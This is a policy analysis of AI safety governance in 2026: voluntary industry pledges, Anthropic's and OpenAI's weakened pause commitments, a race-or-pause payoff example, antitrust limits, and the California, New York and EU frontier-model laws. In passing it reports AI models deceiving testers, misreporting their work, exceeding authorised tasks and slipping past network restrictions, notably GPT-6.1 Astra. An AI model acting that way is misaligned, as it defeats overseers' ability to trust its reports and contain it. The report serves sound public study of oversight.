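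Others worry about giving the government more power over AI companies. In June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order also gave officials a role in choosing which partners get early access. Londono said this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The concern has some basis, since the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic has sued to overturn the decision.

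But keeping safety promises voluntary does not remove this danger. The export controls on Fable 5 that same month did not depend on an AI licensing law. In August, officials met the leading companies to settle how the government would review frontier models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the rules were secret. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might protect an unpopular company better than an informal arrangement that officials can change without telling anyone. It could also give a hostile administration more tools, so its effect would depend heavily on how Congress writes it.

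### The case against relying on promises

Casar objects that weapons of mass destruction are too dangerous to leave to a promise that a company can break without penalty. A company that spends money on safeguards and refuses some customers bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who have never used its product. Its competitors can attract the customers it turns away. Even executives who sincerely want strong safeguards may weaken them if they expect competitors to weaken theirs.

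The companies' retreat from their pause pledges fits this argument, though they may also have concluded that their earlier thresholds were badly designed. The Future of Life Institute finds the pattern especially troubling because leaders of these companies have publicly called for a pause while weakening their own commitments to one.

Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that biosecurity requires governments to set clear triggers for action before a crisis, in addition to voluntary safeguards. The Accord has no such triggers. Without them, a company and the government could receive the same alarming test result and argue about what to do while the model stayed on sale.

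Self-regulation also depends on trust in the people who sign, because the Accord offers little assurance beyond their word. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on whether he had counted all the chips Nvidia shipped to the company Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues reported that she later claimed he had "demonstrably lied to Congress". Huang said he had been unaware that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. The dispute is about export controls, and nobody has shown that Nvidia broke the Accord, but Huang is one of its signatories.

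OpenAI, one of the signatories, has itself argued for binding rules. In June, it called for a national law that would include compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. It said that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. In *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, The Decoder suspected mixed motives, since compulsory testing would favour large, rich companies and could keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. These possible motives are a good reason to examine the details of OpenAI's proposal, but they do not make its argument wrong.

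A pledge also covers only the companies that sign it. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not. A group looking for help with a weapon can choose whichever company has the weakest safeguards, so careful companies may shift some of the danger to other companies instead of removing it. American law would have a similar gap with foreign open-weight models, but it could bind every company that sells to Americans.

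Voluntary pledges may also make governments and the public less inclined to ask for more. Wang and colleagues warn that an announcement can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. So far the public does not seem reassured. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the Accord, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

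AI companies' expertise is a convincing reason to let them decide how to test a model, because an official is unlikely to design a better jailbreak contest than the people who built the classifier. It is a much less convincing reason to let them decide whether the model passed. The Accord partly addresses this by bringing in outside auditors, but the company still decides what counts as a pass and what to do after a failure.

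### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, companies backed the Dumfries House Principles, which treat biological weapons as a matter for governments. The ten principles are named after the Scottish country house where King Charles III met AI executives in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises transatlantic discussions, ran the confidential talks that followed and published the principles at a Buckingham Palace reception. The participants included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

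One principle concerns "red lines", or things that nobody should let AI do. According to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), the document says that red lines on bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement, and that those who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable. By contrast, the Accord relies on each company to regulate itself and mentions no other country. The principle does not specify what companies should do before governments agree.

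The principles are no more enforceable than the Accord. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", and companies do not have to report on their actions. Reports conflict on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, described Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while Freedom Bunker reported that they had helped to draft the text but that none had formally signed it. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggested that critics could at least cite the principles against the companies later.

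Huang, who did not attend the launch, had argued at the September meeting that each company should take responsibility for releasing its products safely and that a coordinated pause was the wrong approach. Days later he said in an interview that if laboratories cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down", although the Accord gives nobody the power to do that.

Governments already have a statement of shared concern, so an international agreement on bioweapons would have to go further. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 acknowledged that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI. He hopes leaders will ratify it at a summit in Manchester in November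 2027 (WSOC-TV, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). In the meantime, companies will mostly keep setting their own red lines on biological weapons through the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

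## Company safety policies and the promise to pause

A threshold in a safety framework matters only if the company acts when a model reaches it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional form of that promise, arguing that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. OpenAI has a milder clause that reflects the same concern.

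### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for a level. Scaling meant making AI more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms. The promise covered training as well as release because a thief could steal a model that Anthropic never released.

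Anthropic also described what would trigger a pause. It would test a model each time its effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which the real danger began. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the warning would come at 100, and a model tested at 99 units without a warning would be tested again by 396. If a test gave a warning before the next safety level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. It would resume only once the measures were in place, or if it found that the test had been too sensitive. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

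If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed for an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

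Anthropic could always change the promise, because its board could amend the policy. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, it expanded the kinds of insider whose thefts its security did not have to stop. These changes were fairly small, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

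### What changed in February 2026

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It hopes to promote the industry-wide measures by example and by lobbying, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The change made little difference to safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as those it adopted in May 2025, and expects these to meet its own recommendation for the industry. The gap between its plans and its recommendation is much wider for models that could help expert teams create new weapons that could cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that companies protect such models so well that even well-funded,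 well-staffed groups would be unlikely to steal them or reliably break their safeguards. But it plans to extend protections of the May 2025 standard, which was not designed to stop a determined state, to more kinds of use. Anthropic could therefore sell such a model with weaker protections than it believes the industry needs.

The new thresholds also leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the 2025 threshold covered. OpenAI had already moved both into a category for further research in April 2025. As a result, neither company's framework had a specific threshold for the one kind of weapon on which Amazon's model later gave material uplift.

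Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. The policy does not require a delay if the race is close and even one competitor lacks strong safety measures. A pause would set Anthropic back the most in that situation, which may also be the most likely one.

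Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, though a company doesn't need a policy to do so. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The public gets more information in exchange for the weaker promise. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are already dangerous, it must explain the comparison and get its board's approval. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These rules make it easier to see when the company falls short of its own recommendations, but they do not oblige it to stop.

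### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that the old thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported had not settled the question either. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result was unlikely to persuade them. The political climate in Washington had also turned against regulation.

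Some of the safeguards for later levels may also be more than any single company can achieve. RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND calls it "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic could have met the higher standards, but they do not explain why it should no longer promise to pause. The 2023 policy already required the company to stop if it could not put the safeguards in place. Unclear thresholds do not necessarily make such a policy unworkable either. In 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that they were needed.

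Anthropic's main argument is about competition. If one developer paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but it is very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before finding out how hard it would be to keep. On the other hand, a company that expects to break a promise should say so beforehand.

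An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". That impression was reasonable, because the 2023 exception was for an emergency on the scale of a reckless rogue state, not ordinary commercial competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

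Critics can also point out that the new promise lapses just when keeping it would hurt the company's competitive position. A company with a comfortable lead can wait without falling behind, and a company whose competitors are all careful loses little by matching them. But the original policy did have some effect while it was in force. Anthropic says that it developed its weapons classifiers to comply with the policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic kept those classifiers, which lost it some customers and used some of its computing power but did not require it to stop training.

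### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its safety framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the provision included Max Tegmark.

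The full clause is more restrictive than the summary suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to show that they are.

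If a careless company releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the requirement to be more protective than its competitor. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as other companies' safeguards get weaker. Reflection's comparison of Beam with an existing open-weight model has the same weakness.

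OpenAI's clause would let it reduce safeguards after a competitor has acted, whereas Anthropic's policy lets it keep training while it is concerned about what competitors may do. Anthropic's exception is broader in that the company does not have to identify a particular dangerous release. OpenAI's could weaken protection against weapons more directly, because it applies to safeguards that are already working. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, as the Future of Life Institute reported in July.

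Some researchers doubt that OpenAI's framework would guarantee much even without this clause. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the text demands, encourages, allows or forbids, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. One reason for concern is that an internal safety group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

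Who applies the framework also matters. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

### Why two companies may both race

Anthropic's argument about competition describes a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for each company.

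| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A is one point better off racing in either case, and so is B. So both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Neither company has to be greedy or foolish for this to happen, and neither can fix it by pausing alone, which would reduce its own result from 1 to 0.

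Now suppose a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. Racing alone is then worth 2 instead of 4, and racing together is worth −1 instead of 1. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and −1 by racing. Pausing is now one point better in either case, so both companies pause and get 3, and neither is penalized.

Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect if the companies expect to incur it. If the government catches only 40% of the companies that race, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8, and racing is still worthwhile. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If B is in a country that does not impose one, A pauses and gets 0, while B races and gets 4. This is worse for A than having no law, which is why opponents of an American pause often mention China.

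The example leaves out that there are more than two companies, that they can slow down without stopping, and that each may find it hard to tell what the others are doing. The numbers also don't include harm to the public, which could suffer from a catastrophe despite having no say in the race. A government might therefore want a pause even if both companies would prefer to race.

Companies also make such choices repeatedly. Suppose two companies agree to pause until one of them races, after which both will race for good. A company that breaks the agreement gains one point immediately but loses two in every later round, so it ends up worse off on average if the chance of each further round is greater than one in three. This might sustain a voluntary pause between companies that expect to compete for decades. The reasoning would be much less reassuring if they thought the first to build superintelligence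 would win permanently.

Finally, the companies may not want to race alone. If A fears a catastrophe so much that racing alone is worth only 2 to it, it will prefer to pause as long as B does too. Two such companies would each need only good evidence that the other had paused, not a penalty. Inspectors might therefore be enough if company leaders have preferences like these, whereas a penalty would be needed under the original payoffs.

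### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent decision by OpenAI is evidence that competition does not always push AI companies to release their models. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

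In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Jain described the problem as one of staying "within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called OpenAI's decision to shelve it a rare case of a major developer doing so on safety grounds.

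No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and it gave up a product launch in the middle of a close race. But it had commercial as well as ethical reasons, since businesses do not want software that misreports its work or uses outside services without permission. The decision is good evidence that a company will delay a model that misbehaves, but weaker evidence that it will delay one that works well for its customers and is dangerous to everyone else.

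OpenAI also did not stop development. It planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's interruptions of training are closer to what Anthropic promised in 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, as saying the affected work would wait for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. In September the company temporarily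 halted some training again after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. These pauses must have been expensive, but they followed the Hugging Face break-in and another containment failure, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to an incident than of whether it would stop before one.

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were deception and exceeding its authority, which are closer to loss of control than to misuse, so they are limited evidence about weapons. The earlier Astra model is a more relevant comparison. OpenAI judged that it had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for that model's release. If OpenAI treated a dangerous ability in biology the same way, it would add protections and sell the model, and the public's safety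 would depend on how good those protections were.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise, its chief executive called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). Amodei was worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and he cited the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of what could go wrong.

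Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access to their systems, similar to an employee's. They would then agree on common safety rules that limited unchecked progress, and governments would eventually cooperate across borders, including with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal but said the details needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

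If these leaders meant what they said, they would prefer a joint pause to racing alone, and evaluators could provide the assurance they need. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was not convinced. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, but Karpf replied that examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties on banks. Evaluators without such backing could reveal that a company had broken a promise, but the company might still profit from breaking it.

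Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

### Antitrust limits on a joint pause

Companies that want to pause together face a legal problem. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers benefit when companies compete to offer something better. A good motive is not usually a defence. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

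On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and praise from several executives for the same essay is not one by itself. Asking the government for regulation is also generally lawful. But the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to discourage detailed talks about delaying models.

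Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver, which is true of much of it. Companies can probably share information about jailbreaks without agreeing on release dates. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that joint limits and expensive rules would protect large companies from new competitors. It also notes that METR, an evaluator that says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

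These objections are stronger against a private agreement than against a law. Companies negotiating their own limits could agree on a pace that suits them and call it safety, but a law would not require them to agree on anything. Amodei wrote that "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies" would be the most effective method, since it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. A badly written law could still favour the largest companies, but a law could exempt small developers and would at least be public.

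### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

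Anthropic has long defended building AI it considers dangerous by arguing that less careful or authoritarian actors would otherwise control the technology. If the two-company example holds, Anthropic has reason to race while campaigning for rules against racing, because a penalty would leave it better off too. But every company in the race can make the same defence, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is safer than the others. The critics are right that Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, though several of its competitors have weakened similar promises.

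Twelve days later, Amodei answered part of the criticism in a second essay. He called for legislation that included a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, and said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to his post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Under his proposals, the government could block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release. Six weeks is a significant delay in such a fast race, and Anthropic accepted it without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But the company chose the length of the delay itself, and its policy would have allowed a shorter one.

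## Laws that require safety plans from AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy, and since 1 January 2026 the state has been able to fine them for breaking it. The act also protects whistleblowers, the news site CalMatters (2025) reported. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union regulates the most capable models through its AI Act. None of these laws forbids more powerful AI, but they don't leave safety entirely to companies' promises. Companies had kept only about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023.

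The table shows the main provisions as they stand in December 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million | Any provider of such a model |
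| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to take a model off the market | No | No | Yes |

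### Which models and dangers the laws cover

All three laws identify the most capable models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted, California's threshold is higher than the EU's, by a factor of ten. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore cross California's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

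A compute threshold is convenient because a company can work out before training whether the law will apply. But compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A company can train a fairly small model on a larger one's answers, and Anthropic found that this can pass on dangerous abilities. An early draft of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, expressly covered models copied from a frontier model in this way. The final law does not, so a copy that stays below 10²⁶ operations falls outside it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

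California and New York define weapons risk in the same words. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers three ways a model could do this: giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

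The definition excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form, which addresses the complaint that chatbots only repeat what people can find online. But the public source has to be something "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help. The reasoning Reflection used when it compared Beam with an existing open-weight model wouldn't satisfy the exclusion.

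The EU's term, "systemic risk", is much broader. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole (copy of the AI Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission, the EU's executive, has said that companies must address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents as systemic risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission also named loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation.

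### What companies must publish and report

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its model weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. About every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries matter for loss of control because a company may run its most capable model internally long before customers see it.

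A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published documents, but must keep the full versions for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The state can enforce this rule more easily than general consumer law because it doesn't have to show that customers cared about biosecurity when they subscribed.

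Smaller companies that train a frontier model must publish a basic report and notify the state of serious incidents. But the penalty clauses in both states cover only large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could ignore these duties without risking the fine.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. The break-ins of summer 2026 injured nobody, so SB 53 would have required the developers to report them only if the models had deceived the developers in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That is arguable for OpenAI's models, which got past a barrier, but hard to argue for Anthropic's, which had been told they were in a simulation. The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September probably didn't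 qualify either, since the company had found no resulting harm.

California's legislators deliberately narrowed this part of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final votes, lists the narrowing among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Other changes included removing the independent audits that would have been required from 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The narrower definition spares companies from reporting every suspicious conversation. But the legislature had said it wanted the reports to alert officials to emerging dangers, and a rule that mostly applies after someone has been hurt gives officials little early warning.

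New York's shorter deadline doesn't change this, because its definition of an incident is the same. The 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, according to the final text from the New York State Senate (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules requiring companies to disclose more. But the RAISE Act lacks California's whistleblower protections, as the law firm Davis Polk pointed out.

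### Following a plan or meeting a standard

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require AI developers to write, publish and follow safety plans, but don't set the standards those plans must meet. According to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". The laws work like a city rule that every restaurant must write a hygiene plan, post it by the door and follow it. Under that rule, the city could penalize a restaurant for breaking its own plan, but not for keeping raw chicken warm if the plan allowed it. To prevent that, the city could set the temperature at which restaurants must keep raw chicken.

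Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore comply in very different ways. One might promise to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, while the other might promise only to add a filter before selling such a model. If the first company then sold its model, the state could fine it, even though the second could legally sell a model just as dangerous. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because stricter promises carry more legal risk.

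A company can also weaken its plan. California and New York require it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. Neither law prohibits a developer from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic dropped one from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Both laws also allow a framework like OpenAI's, which lets the company lower its safeguards when a competitor does.

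The fines are modest for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's 3% fine would cost it $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. California can fine a company for each violation, and the embarrassment of a public lawsuit may matter more than the money. Even so, the fine alone would give a company little financial reason to hold back a new model that it expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars.

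The early draft of the RAISE Act would have set a loose standard by forbidding a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would also have allowed the state's attorney general to ask a court to stop violations, and required a yearly outside audit. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the version that the legislature had passed, on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law into line with California's. They also reduced the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York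 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Hochul had a point. Courts often decide whether a risk was unreasonable, but usually after an accident, with evidence of what went wrong and of what careful competitors do. A developer would have had to make that judgement before release, about an event that has never happened, while experiments on weapons uplift still give conflicting results. If a rule only requires companies to disclose their plans, officials don't have to choose a level of safety before anyone knows the right one, and the disclosures give them some of the evidence they would need to choose it.

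But vagueness is a reason to write a clearer standard, and doesn't necessarily justify having none. In May, Andrew Gounardes, the state senator behind the amended RAISE Act, introduced another bill (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require the new office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year. This would let specialists fill in the details and change them as models improve. But the deadline is more than two years after he introduced the bill, while only 15 months passed between Anthropic's first stricter safeguards and its admission that a model could seriously help a malicious user.

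### Whether a regulator could stop a dangerous model

Suppose a developer's own trial shows that its new model would make a novice twice as likely to complete a biological weapon, and the company decides to sell it anyway. Under SB 53, the legal consequences depend on what the company wrote in its framework. If it had promised to withhold such a model, California's attorney general could sue for a fine. If it had promised only to add a classifier, and did so, it would have followed its framework. The Act does not let the state take the model off the market in either case.

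The same is true in New York. The RAISE Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This is a little like a licence, but the statement covers who owns the company and whom officials should contact, not how dangerous its models are. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees the company owes.

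The EU's AI Act differs in requiring companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, not only to follow a plan. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also demand better safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can require corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explained. It could therefore act against the model in the example even if the developer had kept every promise.

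Even so, companies make most of the initial decisions in Europe too. They must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but they don't need its permission to release it. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which they can use to show that they comply. Each signatory writes its own framework, decides how much risk is acceptable and promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. To challenge the result, the Commission must first notice a problem and build a case.

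Enforcing the EU AI Act takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal demands for information, some of them about safety, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these demands as a first step, which officials can follow with their own evaluation, corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrictions on the model.

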